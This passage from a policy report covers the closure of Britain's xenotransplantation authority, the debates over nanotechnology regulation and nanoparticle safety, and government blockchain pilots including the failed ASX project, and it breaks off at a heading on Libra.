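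Frontline reports that the move was said to show a new commitment to the field, and that the company denied leaving because of animal rights protests. Brown instead describes Novartis withdrawing Imutran's funding almost overnight, just as leaked reports claimed that negative findings had been concealed. Novartis was still paying for research, so Brown's account of a sudden withdrawal fits the British company better than the whole field. Immerge's president, Julia Greenstein, conceded in PharmaVoice's *Animal Farm* (2002) that the field's short-term promises "haven't come to fruition".

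UKXIRA had already lowered its hopes, but it was no less worried about viruses. In its third annual report, it concluded that it might never be possible to protect the public from infection (Woolf, 2001, *Pig organ transplants 'too risky' for humans*). According to PET, UKXIRA member Herb Sewell told the *British Medical Journal* that scientists had found at least five more pig viruses and were unsure how much they mattered.

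With no trials to oversee, UKXIRA had little to do. Its last annual report covered the period to September 2003, and according to the notes of a meeting in May 2006 there was "currently very little going on". The government closed the authority on 12 December 2006 and seems to have offered no fuller official explanation than that remark. *The regulation of xenotransplantation in the United Kingdom after UKXIRA* (Williamson, Fox and McLean, 2007) says the closure happened "quietly".

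New guidance divided up the work. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would authorise trials of anything that counted as a medicine, and research ethics committees would review research on NHS patients. The Gene Therapy Advisory Committee would act as the ethics committee for genetically modified products. UKXIRA had required doctors to treat every xenotransplant as research, but now a doctor could also ask a clinical governance committee to approve one as experimental treatment.

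This system was stronger in that medicines law also covered private clinics and made an unauthorised trial a crime. But Beyleveld and colleagues doubted that a whole pig organ was a medicine. If it were, they argued, experimental transplants between humans would have to count as medicines trials too. The new arrangements might therefore not cover the organs that had led the government to set up UKXIRA. Williamson and colleagues objected more broadly that the technology still needed specialist expertise and national oversight.

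### Pig organs return

One biotechnology researcher told Brown and Michael that "phase one" was ending and wondered whether there would be a phase two. The second phase began in 2022, when American surgeons transplanted a heart from a genetically modified pig into a living patient. Pig kidney transplants followed from 2024. The first successes lasted about 60 days each, according to ISOU.

Much of the difference came from gene editing, which allows scientists to change DNA at chosen points. Ravanan (2026), writing for the Royal College of Pathologists, describes pigs that lack three sugars that human antibodies attack. Scientists have also added human proteins that make the organ more compatible with the patient's blood. Selective breeding or editing can also deal with PERVs, so part of the old hazard has been reduced, not just postponed.

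The FDA approved clinical trials of pig kidneys in 2025, and of hearts and livers in 2026. The liver trial passes the patient's blood through a pig liver outside the body, much as Imutran had proposed in 1998. The best individual result so far came from a pig kidney given to Tim Andrews, an American, in early 2025. It kept him off dialysis for a record 271 days and was the first to serve as a bridge to a human transplant, according to Kuta (2026), in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive for a Record*. The researchers quoted by Miller (2026), in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant*, also describe it as a bridge. This is progress, but it falls well short of the 1990s promise, because a patient who uses a pig kidney as a bridge still needs a human one.

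### What Britain has now

When ISOU published its recommendations in December 2025, nobody had carried out a xenotransplant in Britain. Existing law covered the welfare of source animals and the release of genetically modified ones, and the MHRA regulated animal cells and tissues. But no regulator was clearly responsible for whole animal organs, so the doubt Beyleveld and colleagues had raised nearly twenty years earlier remained unresolved. Laboratories also had no validated tests for some pig infections in human recipients.

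ISOU recommended making the MHRA the lead regulator and limiting the first transplants to adults in clinical trials. It also recommended building the capacity to test recipients and their contacts, and setting up a time-limited committee to advise ministers across departments. The committee would restore much of UKXIRA's role. Ravanan reported in July 2026 that ministers had accepted the recommendations and that British patients might join trials in the next few years. Britain's surveillance will remain mostly at the planning stage until the testing capacity exists.

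Much of the old knowledge survived on paper, but Britain no longer had a group of people whose job was to keep it current. ISOU wanted to restore the 2006 guidance, which is available in a government web archive, and keep its definition of xenotransplantation, though it would need to remove references to bodies that no longer exist. The Wellcome Collection has digitised UKXIRA's *Annual report* (2000), and McLean and Williamson's book covers the law and ethics up to about 2003. Since its founding in 1998, the non-governmental International Xenotransplantation Association has worked on standards with the World Health Organization, according to *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*. But the association exists to advance the technology, so it cannot replace an independent regulator.

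### Was the authority a waste?

UKXIRA is easy to call a waste because it approved nothing and closed fifteen years before the first pig heart transplant. Imutran's science failed for reasons unrelated to the regulator, so the authority may not have prevented any infections. ISOU also found no evidence that PERVs had ever passed from pigs to people.

Ministers in 1997 did not know any of that. Companies were talking about trials within a year or two, and in 1998 Imutran was still waiting for the results of a study of about 160 people who had already received living pig tissue. A new human virus could have cost far more than a committee, so under the rule that compares expected savings with cost, even a small chance of one justified the expense. Britain was not over-prepared, and if anything it could have done more, since it never gave the authority the legal powers that both sides had asked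 for.

The case against the closure is stronger, but closing the committee was itself reasonable. A standing committee with no applications tends to lose its best members, and much of what its experts knew in 2006 would have been out of date once gene editing arrived. The mistake was to leave the legal status of whole organs unclear and let the guidance lapse, with no national body responsible for noticing when the field revived. The closure fits the reactive habits of British bioscience regulation described in *'Reflex regulation'* (2012), which uses xenotransplantation as one of its two case studies.

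The hazard had not entirely gone away. Wright noted in 2006 that a centre in Mexico was offering diabetics insulin-producing pig cells, and that in 2003 a fifth of the countries in a Council of Europe survey required no specific authorisation for xenotransplantation. After UKXIRA closed, a British patient could still have been treated abroad and come home with living pig cells.

### What a dormant capacity would have looked like

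The government could have closed the committee and still kept its functions at low cost. One named official at the MHRA could have spent part of each year following trials abroad, updating the guidance and keeping a list of outside experts who had agreed to return if needed. The list should have included neurologists and virologists as well as transplant surgeons. A public laboratory that already studied animal viruses could have maintained tests for the main pig infections and stored samples from any patient treated overseas. Parliament could have settled the legal status of whole organs once, at almost no continuing cost.

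Suppose all this had cost £200,000 a year, an invented figure that allows for some staff time and a laboratory contract. The total over fifteen years would have been £3 million, which would have been worth spending for any chance above 0.3% of preventing a £1 billion loss. Most of the benefit would have come after the technology returned in 2022, and an estimate made in 2006 would have had to allow for the fact that it might never return.

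A dormant arrangement also needs a trigger, so that reviving it does not depend on a minister noticing the news. The trigger could have been either an application to any major regulator to transplant an animal organ into a person, or the first such transplant anywhere. The 2022 heart operation would have met the second condition, and the experts could have started work that month with up-to-date guidance.

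## Nanotechnology: debate about self-replicating machines and slow work on particle safety

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Britain's xenotransplantation authority prepared for a product that didn't arrive while the authority existed. By contrast, nanotechnology products such as sunscreens and stain-resistant clothes soon reached the shops, but much of the public argument was about tiny self-copying machines that nobody had built.

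Materials can behave differently at the nanoscale, partly because small particles have so much surface relative to their volume. A solid cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. The same material divided into cubes 10 nanometres across has a surface area of 600 square metres, so far more of its atoms can react with whatever is nearby. This can make the material a better catalyst and its dust more harmful to the lungs.

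### Assemblers and the "next industrial revolution"

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules one at a time. Because an assembler could build another assembler, manufacturing might become extremely cheap. In 1989, physicists at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a former nanotechnology student, this took 22 hours at close to absolute zero, but the picture of the atoms made Drexler's idea look real.

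In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the first national programme of its kind. He spoke of molecular computers the size of a teardrop with the power of the fastest supercomputers. The founding document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), was subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Congress provided $464 million in the first year, and annual funding grew to $1.9 billion by 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

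Much nanotechnology research was older than the label. *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes nanotechnology as an umbrella term that gathered existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry under "golden" promises. The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports Franz Seifert and Camilo Fautz's argument that hype surrounded nanotechnology from the beginning and justified its funding programmes, which would mean that hype helped to create the field.

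### How analysts arrived at a trillion dollars

In 2000 a workshop at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, estimated that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Consultants then produced larger figures, and by 2007 Cientifica was forecasting $2.95 trillion for 2015, or $1.5 trillion without semiconductors.

Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains that analysts reached such numbers by counting the full price of any product with a nanoscale ingredient. If a $100 dose of a drug contained 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, they counted the whole $100, a thousand times the nanomaterial's value. Lux Research, another consultancy, would count the price of an entire Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. Lux expected pure nanomaterials to bring in about $3.6 billion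 in 2010, compared with roughly $1,500 billion for everything that contained them.

The definition also included old industries. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cited a Lux estimate of a $158 billion market in 2004, 92% of which came from established materials and processes.

Estimates of the nanotechnology market in 2009 differ by a factor of more than 20. *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011), by the NSF official who had proposed the NNI to the White House, put the world market at about a quarter of a trillion dollars. A market report described by Nanowerk (2010) put it at less than $12 billion, counting only nanomaterials, nanoscale devices and the tools for making them, and forecast $26 billion for 2015. Under the broad definition, the original forecast of $1 trillion by 2015 did better than its critics expected. The NSF announced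 that a Lux survey had put revenue above $1 trillion in 2013, two years early (Lab Manager, *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*).

The trillion-dollar forecast came true by its own definition, but it was of almost no use to regulators, who needed to know how many tonnes of loose particles factories were making, who was breathing them in and where they ended up. A small trade in a dusty powder might be more harmful than a trillion dollars' worth of cars and computer chips with the nanomaterial locked inside.

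Nanotechnology did lead to useful products, though mostly through chemistry. The essay comparing it with AI cites quantum dots (crystals whose colour depends on their size), which improve television screens, and the fatty nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Few people call these nanotechnology. The older image of tiny robots persisted, and during the Covid-19 pandemic Reuters had to explain that the vaccines contained no nanorobots.

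### Grey goo and the Drexler-Smalley exchange

Drexler described the most famous danger. If an assembler could copy itself from common materials, one that escaped might go on copying until it had consumed everything around it. People called this "grey goo". In his example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so ten hours allows 36 doublings and produces more than 68 billion replicators. Within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of raw material, which Drexler pointed out they would. The arithmetic is right, but the danger depends on whether anybody could build the first machine and whether it could get what it needed outside a laboratory.

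In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that people should give up some lines of research, partly because of the danger of self-replicating machines. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* then featured a swarm of them. By 2003, according to Anthony Seaton, a professor of medicine who later worked on the British inquiry, Prince Charles had given the fear of such machines the "royal seal of approval".

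Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, thought assemblers were impossible for two reasons. A machine that controls a reaction atom by atom would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens because they are themselves made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them and would not come off.

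The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind. He argued that molecular machines are plainly possible because enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, already bring molecules together in chosen positions. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which severely limits what they can make, and asked what would replace the water. Drexler said his systems would need no solvent because machinery would guide reactive molecules into contact. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, and he accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children".

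The disagreement was about how far mechanical positioning can replace ordinary chemistry. Smalley's objections count heavily against a machine that could build anything, but less against specialised machines that build a few things, since living cells are full of such machines. So far the useful products have come from the self-organising chemistry that Smalley favoured. This is good evidence that his route was easier, but it doesn't prove that Drexler's is impossible. In 2004 Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. By then both sides thought a grey goo accident unlikely, but for different reasons.

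Congress took a small precaution anyway. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed two days after the magazine's issue date, ordered a one-time study of responsible development that included self-replicating machines. One study was a reasonable response to a remote but enormous danger. The National Academies covered the question in a 2006 review and said that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve.

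### The 2004 report changes the subject

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004. The report's working group dismissed grey goo as a concern for the foreseeable future and called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. It was concerned about free particles, which can be inhaled or washed into rivers. Particles fixed inside a tennis racket or a computer chip are much less likely to reach anyone.

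Seaton described how the group reached its conclusions in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), a collection of reflections published five years later. Physicists could assess grey goo from first principles. Scientists knew too little about how small particles affect cells to do the same for toxicity, so the group reasoned from materials that had already harmed people. It used air pollution as the model for roughly round particles and asbestos for carbon nanotubes, which are hollow carbon threads that can be thousands of times longer than they are wide.

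The report made 21 recommendations. It called for regulators to treat nanoparticles as new substances even when the same chemical was already sold as larger particles. It also called for manufacturers to have consumer products assessed for safety, publish details of the tests and label the ingredients. It advised against releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until more was known, and proposed a dedicated centre to study the risks, at a cost of £5–6 million a year for ten years.

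The government welcomed all this but, according to Seaton, set aside almost no new money for the research. Five years later, Britain still had no such centre. Andrew Maynard, who had co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology risks, pointed to a recent paper in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that identified 45 sites worldwide where people were releasing loose nanoparticles to treat soil and groundwater. David Santillo of Greenpeace went through all 21 recommendations and wrote that he had tried to be positive but found it "actually quite difficult". An unnamed contributor from industry listed nine surveys, reviews and consultations that British companies had taken part in, and asked why somebody didn't read them all and act.

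Seaton was less critical. He had thought at the time that his colleagues were asking for too much money, because a group convened to study one problem always wants more spent on it. He considered a theoretical risk from nanoparticles small compared with pandemics or air pollution. He also thought that mentioning asbestos had made people who handled nanotubes more careful, without any Treasury spending.

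### Testing the asbestos comparison

The most important safety result came from Edinburgh in 2008, when Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues, including Seaton and Maynard, published a study in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They injected mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or ordinary carbon particles. They injected the material into the abdominal cavity because its lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. Within a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and scar-like lumps similar to those from long asbestos, while the short or tangled ones had not.

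This fits what toxicologists know about asbestos. The body's scavenger cells swallow small particles and clear them away, but a cell cannot close around a fibre longer than itself, so it keeps releasing substances that damage nearby tissue. The experiment was a pilot. Nobody had shown that people inhale enough long nanotubes, or that the tubes then travel from the lungs to the lining, and the mice did not develop cancer during the short study. But manufacturers could learn from the result to prefer short or tangled tubes where these would work.

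Seaton says the researchers behind this work formed a loose consortium with no specific funding. They already held grants to study asbestos and air pollution. Britain could answer an urgent question about a new material because it had kept up its expertise on asbestos.

### What the United States spent

The 2003 Act gave the NNI a legal basis, authorised $3.679 billion for five agencies over four years and required regular outside reviews to consider ethical and environmental concerns. It also ordered an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study the technology's effects on society. The result was more limited than the centre's name suggested. The NSF met the requirement by funding university research groups in Arizona and California, which had no regulatory power.

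Separate figures for environmental, health and safety research begin in 2007. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures up to 2015. Later figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The shares are calculated from both sets of figures.

| Fiscal year | Whole initiative ($ million) | Safety research ($ million) | Share |
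|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,424.1 | 48.3 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 1,554.4 | 67.9 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 1,701.5 | 74.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 1,912.8 | 90.2 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 1,847.3 | 88.0 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 1,857.3 | 109.9 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 1,550.2 | 115.1 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 1,574.3 | 102.1 | 6.5% |
| 2015 | 1,487.8 | 98.9 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 2,248.3 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122.4 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449.1 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

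The 2009 row leaves out one-off stimulus money. From 2024 the safety column shows the broader category "responsible development", so the fall since 2015 is probably at least as steep as it looks. The jump in 2013 is less impressive than it looks, because safety spending rose by only $5 million while reported defence spending on nanotechnology fell by more than half.

The early figures also overstated how much safety research the government was funding. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked 119 projects that agencies had listed as safety research in 2006 and found that 22 were not mainly about risk. That December a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, reviewed the federal plan for safety research and concluded that it lacked the essential elements of a strategy, such as clear goals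 and a way to measure progress. Agencies had mostly described work they were already doing, and nobody was accountable for filling the gaps.

The government produced a fuller strategy in 2011. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommended a very low limit for nanotubes in workplace air, one microgram per cubic metre, though employers had no legal duty to meet it. The government updated the 2011 strategy in December 2024, according to the National Law Review. Five months later, in his budget request, the president asked Congress to cut the whole initiative by 36% from its 2024 level and the safety category by 71%.

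### European rules, and the trouble with "unique"

The European Union went further in law. Its 2009 cosmetics regulation, which took full effect on 11 July 2013, requires companies to write "(nano)" after any nanomaterial in a list of ingredients and to notify the European Commission six months before selling most products that contain one. The regulation took full effect about nine years after the British report recommended labels. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, came into force in 2007, but specific requirements for nanomaterials applied only from 1 January 2020, about fifteen years after the report recommended treating nanoparticles as new substances.

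Santillo's comments from 2009 help to explain the delay. REACH makes companies register a chemical once they make or import a tonne of it a year, and a tonne of nanoparticles contains an enormous number of particles with a very large total surface area. Officials, companies and campaigners were also still arguing over whether nanotubes counted as graphite, a familiar and lightly regulated form of carbon. Manufacturers saw a chance to avoid a separate registration by describing some nanotubes as rolled-up graphite, a description that is chemically fair but irrelevant to how nanotubes affect the lungs.

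Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, traces such trouble to the original sales pitch for nanotechnology, which attracted investment by promising that matter shows "unique phenomena" at the nanoscale. A regulator who takes this promise seriously cannot rely on existing tests and safety data, because those describe ordinary materials. Klaessig argues that biotechnology had an easier path in this respect because researchers and regulators had learned the same biology, and the products often grew out of ideas that both already knew.

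Frederick Klaessig represented his employer on an industry panel, so he had a stake in how regulators saw nanomaterials, but he also watched the problem arise. At a meeting on international standards, officials from the US Environmental Protection Agency asked why the proposed definition of a nanomaterial said "approximately" and why it left out "unique" phenomena. They needed a definition they could enforce, and the word "unique" had won the funding but didn't help in writing one.

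Klaessig then uses driverless cars to sketch a likely path for AI. He thinks the relevant experience includes earlier automation, work on making algorithms transparent and computer models of biological processes. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what regulators already know. It fits the general-purpose systems that arrived soon afterwards less well, because they don't have a defined job like driving on public roads. Regulators may share less background with the builders of those systems than biologists in government shared with biologists in industry.

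### Nordmann and Guston on speculative ethics

Nordmann, the philosopher who warned of "tunnel visions", thought the sales pitch for nanotechnology had misled ethicists too. *If and Then* (2007) examined arguments of the form "if this technology becomes possible, then we must face these consequences now". Such arguments start with something that might conceivably happen, then drop the "if", so that people debate how to cope with a future that nobody has shown to be likely. Nordmann considered ethical attention scarce, so discussing molecular assemblers or radical improvements to the human body took time away from current technologies. Critics now make a similar complaint about warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

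He is right that a conditional statement gives no reason to believe its first half, however alarming the second half is. But unlikely futures can still deserve attention, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest expense. The important question is whether concern about the speculative danger took money or attention needed for the ordinary one, and in this case the evidence is mixed.

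Richard Jones, a physicist who had followed the debate closely, wrote in 2009 that the British government had been slow to fund research on toxicity, and that as a result toxicity dominated public discussion and crowded out the longer-term consequences of nanotechnology. Fear of grey goo may even have helped the work on particle safety. Seaton recalled that environmental groups and a prince were raising alarms, that opponents were calling for a moratorium, and that a fight like the one over genetically modified crops was brewing. The inquiry began amid that alarm and used it to direct ministers to the better-founded concern about particles.

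David Guston, who directed the Arizona centre that the NSF had funded under the 2003 Act, defended thinking about the future on different grounds. In a 2014 article, he described "anticipatory governance" as a capacity spread across society to manage new technologies while it is still possible to manage them. It involves considering several plausible futures, including the public in the discussion and having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. Nobody has to predict which future will happen, just as people who train for general fitness don't need to know what they will one day have to lift.

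Guston's approach answers Nordmann if the exercises build abilities that are useful in many futures, which makes it similar to capability-based planning. The Edinburgh experiment is a good example of such an ability in use, although it came from long-standing research on asbestos, not from scenario workshops. The approach is weaker on who acts. A university centre can teach engineers to ask better questions, but it cannot set an exposure limit or inspect a factory, and an agency with no staff to spare will gain little from having thought carefully about the future.

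### Did hype help or delay protection?

Hype about nanotechnology's benefits brought in money, some of which went to safety research. The NNI spent almost $800 million on safety between 2007 and 2015, which a less glamorous branch of materials science would probably never have received. But the initiative had received about $5.5 billion from 2001 to 2006, and by the end of that period the government still had no proper plan for studying the risks, even though manufacturers had been selling products throughout.

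Fear of self-replicating machines cost very little, and neither the American study nor the British inquiry took a noticeable sum away from work on particle safety. Grey goo is therefore a poor example of misdirected preparation, even though newspapers gave it far more space than it deserved. The causes of delay in particle safety work included missing test methods, confidential company data, disputes over definitions and ministers who commissioned another review.

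Whether Britain under-prepared depends on what the proposed research centre might have prevented. The centre would have cost at most £60 million over ten years. In the mid-2000s about 2,000 people a year in Britain were dying of mesothelioma, and British transport planners then valued a prevented death at more than £1 million. A year of deaths on that scale was therefore a loss of over £2 billion, and the centre would have paid for itself if it had a 3% chance of preventing one such year. That is a demanding assumption, since industry used far fewer nanotubes than it had used asbestos. Seaton's objection also matters, because even when a programme passes this test, other medical research may save more lives for the same money. On balance, a smaller centre that started in 2005 with nanotubes looks easy to justify, and it would probably have cost less than the delay caused by the rounds of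 consultation.

The absence of known injuries in the first few years could not have shown that nanotubes were safe, because diseases like those caused by asbestos take decades to appear. In July 2009 Maynard and Seaton both wrote that nobody had been harmed. Within weeks, Chinese doctors reported in the *European Respiratory Journal* that seven women who worked with a spray coating had developed serious lung disease, that two had died, and that there were nanoparticles in their lungs. Other specialists thought that fumes and a room with almost no ventilation could explain the illness. The cause remained unsettled, partly because nobody had measured what the women were breathing.

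The NNI could have given safety a fixed share of its budget from its first year, as the Human Genome Project did for ethics. Recent budgets show that a fixed share is not enough on its own, because a budget meant to promote a technology shrinks when enthusiasm moves elsewhere, and safety funding shrinks with it. The 2026 request would also cut safety's share. NIOSH, which does much of the work on protecting people who handle these materials, received $10.5 million from the initiative in 2024 and would receive nothing under the 2026 request.

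## Blockchain: public pilots that faded and financial rules that lasted

The American nanotechnology budget covered both promotion and protection, but with blockchain, different parts of government mostly handled the two. From about 2015, technology and industry departments looked for ways to use blockchain in public services, while finance ministries worried about the private currencies that ran on it. Most of the public-service pilots had little lasting effect, but the financial rules are still in force.

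### When a shared ledger is useful

A blockchain is a database that many participants hold identical copies of. It groups new records into blocks, and each block includes a short code calculated from the contents of the previous one. If someone altered an old record, the code in the next block would no longer match, so the other participants would notice. The participants also need a rule for agreeing on what to add. In Bitcoin, anyone can compete to add a block by solving a computing puzzle, which is slow and uses a lot of electricity. In a "permissioned" ledger, only chosen members can add records, which is faster but requires everyone to trust whoever chooses the members.

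A blockchain makes sense when several organisations must write to the same record and none trusts another to keep it. If they all trust one keeper, an ordinary database is usually cheaper and faster. *The National Blockchain Roadmap* (2020), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, repeats a rule of thumb from the US Department of Homeland Security. Under that rule, blockchain suits a task that needs at least three of four things: multiple copies of the data, openness, records that nobody can change, and a way for the parties to agree on entries.

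A ledger cannot verify that a record was true when somebody entered it. If a dealer registers a fake diamond as genuine, a blockchain will preserve the false record.

### Promises in Britain and Australia

In early 2016, Mark Walport, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, made the case for government use of shared ledgers in *Distributed Ledger Technology*. He thought they could help the state collect taxes, deliver benefits, issue passports and record who owns land. Two ministers wrote in the foreword that the world might be witnessing an explosion of creative potential. One chapter suggested using the technology against VAT fraud and error across the EU, where the annual shortfall was between €151 billion and €193 billion, and rated the technology "technologically ready". Yet Walport wrote in his summary that it was at a very early stage, with unsolved problems of privacy, security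 and scale.

Walport also used the argument from urgency that Joly describes, writing that if the government waited for perfect solutions, it would miss the chance to shape the technology and the country might lose economically. His best recommendation was to coordinate, report and assess government trials much as doctors do with clinical trials. Following it would have meant deciding in advance what counted as success, comparing each ledger with an ordinary database, and publishing the failures.

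In 2018, at the personal request of Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull, the Australian government gave its Digital Transformation Agency A$700,000 to find out where blockchain could help public services. That October the agency's chief digital officer, Peter Alexander, told a Senate committee that there was a better technology for every use of blockchain one would consider at the time, according to the hearing record reproduced by Gerard (2018), in *Transcript*. He said blockchain suits dealings between strangers, whereas a government paying someone a benefit wants to know who they are and what they are entitled to. He added that most of the hype came from companies with something to sell.

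Riley reports in *DTA dumps on blockchain, again* that the agency finished the work after spending only A$200,000. It told departments that blockchain was a solution looking for a problem, and it declined to write a national roadmap because it thought governments should plan around people's problems rather than a technology.

The industry department published a roadmap anyway, in February 2020. It cited Gartner's forecast that blockchain would generate more than US$175 billion a year in business value by 2025 and more than US$3 trillion by 2030. Alexander had told the Senate that blockchain was at the top of a hype cycle, and his agency had also taken advice from Gartner, so the government got both the warning and the forecast from the same consultancy. The roadmap raised the concern that worry about hype might "unduly limit" decision-makers' appetite for the technology. Its eight-member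 advisory committee included the head of the industry's trade association and the founder of Everledger, a company that recorded the origins of diamonds on a blockchain.

### Estonia's reputation as a blockchain state

Both governments presented Estonia as proof that a state could run on blockchain. Walport praised KSI, a system built by the Estonian company Guardtime, and wrote that it appeared to make illegal acts by insiders impossible. Australia's roadmap cited a paper by the consultancy PwC for the claim that KSI backed Estonia's health, property and business registries, and it recommended that officials study the country's example.

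KSI takes a short digital fingerprint of each record, adds the time, and links the fingerprints together. If someone later changes a record, its fingerprint will no longer match, so an official can check whether a file is the one that existed on a given date. This is useful for Estonia, which suffered a massive cyberattack in 2007. But the system detects tampering without preventing it, and the records themselves stay in ordinary government databases.

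Researchers have also questioned whether KSI counts as a blockchain. *Blockchain-based application at a governmental level* (Semenzin, Rozas and Hassan, 2022) draws on a month of fieldwork in Tallinn in 2019, seven interviews and 15 documents. According to a summary by the researchers' group, P2P Models, government informants described KSI as a private blockchain run by a few trusted operators. Some of the cryptocurrency enthusiasts they met said such a closed system was not a blockchain. The researchers concluded that the technology had reinforced existing central control, despite talk of decentralisation. The interviews can't settle the definition, but they show that people who agreed on how the system worked could still disagree about whether it was a blockchain.

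The claim that X-Road, the network through which Estonian agencies exchange data, uses blockchain is wrong. *There is no blockchain technology in X-Road*, published in 2018 by NIIS, the institute that develops the network, explains the confusion. X-Road uses cryptographic hashes, as blockchains do, but many systems used them before blockchain existed. NIIS had to repeat its denial three years later in *There's No Distributed Ledger Technology (DLT) in X-Road*. Estonia's real achievements were electronic identity cards and agencies that share data, so a minister from another country who credited blockchain with them might have bought the wrong technology.

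### Forty-three aid projects, and one that kept running

In 2018 three evaluation specialists, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, searched the internet for uses of blockchain in international development and found 43, often described with grand claims. According to ICTworks, a website on technology in aid, they found no documentation or evidence of the claimed results, and no practical lessons like those available for other technologies. TechCentral.ie's *Blockchain* reports that they also asked several providers directly about results, without success.

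The review showed only that nobody had published results, but the trade press reported that purported successes had turned out to be failures. Many of the projects were young, and a web search would miss an evaluation kept in an agency's files. Still, organisations with good results usually publish them, and an aid agency deciding whether to copy a project in 2018 had no published results to use. Pisa and Juden of the Center for Global Development had argued that the main obstacles often lie outside the technology. For example, a land registry on a blockchain does not help a farmer whose claim to the land is in dispute.

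The World Food Programme's Building Blocks did last. It gives refugees accounts for buying food and records the payments on a permissioned ledger. By 2025 it had supported about six million people and transferred more than US$760 million, according to the UN Innovation Network's *How the Building Blocks blockchain network is transforming humanitarian aid*. WFP's *Building Blocks* gives an earlier total of US$555 million in 25 million transactions, with US$3.5 million saved in bank fees. The saving was about 0.6% of the money transferred, or 14 cents per transaction. These are the programme's own figures, and they don't show how much an ordinary database would have saved by cutting out the same banks.

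The better argument for Building Blocks is that it helps agencies work together. UN Women joined in 2019, and WFP counted 159 participating organisations in 2025. When many charities help the same families, a shared record can show that one family has received two food payments and another none. Aid agencies may also be reluctant to let a rival keep the master list, which is close to the problem blockchain was designed to solve. Until a second organisation joined, the programme would probably have worked as well with a normal database.

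Australia awarded Everledger, which Walport had praised, A$3 million to track critical minerals, the larger of two *Blockchain Pilot Grants*. *Brisbane blockchain provenance startup Everledger placed in administration after funding evaporates* (Startup Daily, 2023) reported that the company went into administration in May 2023 after an investor failed to pay a second instalment. By then it had attracted A$54.7 million, according to a newspaper report quoted by Jeweller Magazine. Running out of money doesn't prove that the ledger failed, but customers had paid for a lasting record of where their goods came from, and that service depended on one company staying in business.

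### The Australian stock exchange

Australia's roadmap also showcased the project that became the most expensive failure. ASX, which runs the country's main stock exchange, announced in late 2017 that it would use blockchain to replace CHESS, the system that records share ownership and completes trades. The chief executive promised lower costs for customers and a place for Australia "at the forefront of innovation in financial markets". When the roadmap appeared, ASX expected the new system to start in the first half of 2021.

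ASX later moved the date to April 2023. On 10 February 2022 it told investors that the project was "progressing well", and about six weeks later it warned of a probable delay. That August it brought in the consultancy Accenture, which found the system no more than 63% complete, according to Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*. ASX stopped the project in November 2022 and wrote off A$245–255 million. In 2026 it admitted that the February 2022 statement had been misleading, and the Federal Court ordered it to pay a A$20.5 million penalty, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) by ASIC, the financial regulator.

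Stockbrokers and software firms had also spent money preparing for the system, and a programme of up to A$70 million helped cover their costs. ASX has since chosen conventional technology. The first part of the new system went live on 20 April 2026, and the second should follow in 2029 at a cost of A$270 million to A$320 million, according to Business News Australia's *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements*.

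Blockchain was only one cause of the ASX project's failure. Accenture criticised the project's timetables and communication as well as its complexity, and large software projects often fail even without new technology. Exchanges in Germany and Switzerland have used blockchain in less complex systems. But ASX already ran the register, and brokers had to rely on ASX whatever software it used, so the project did not need a shared ledger to make up for the lack of a central record keeper. Applying the Homeland Security test, which is on the same page of the roadmap as the showcase, would have raised the question of whether a shared ledger was needed.

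### Libra

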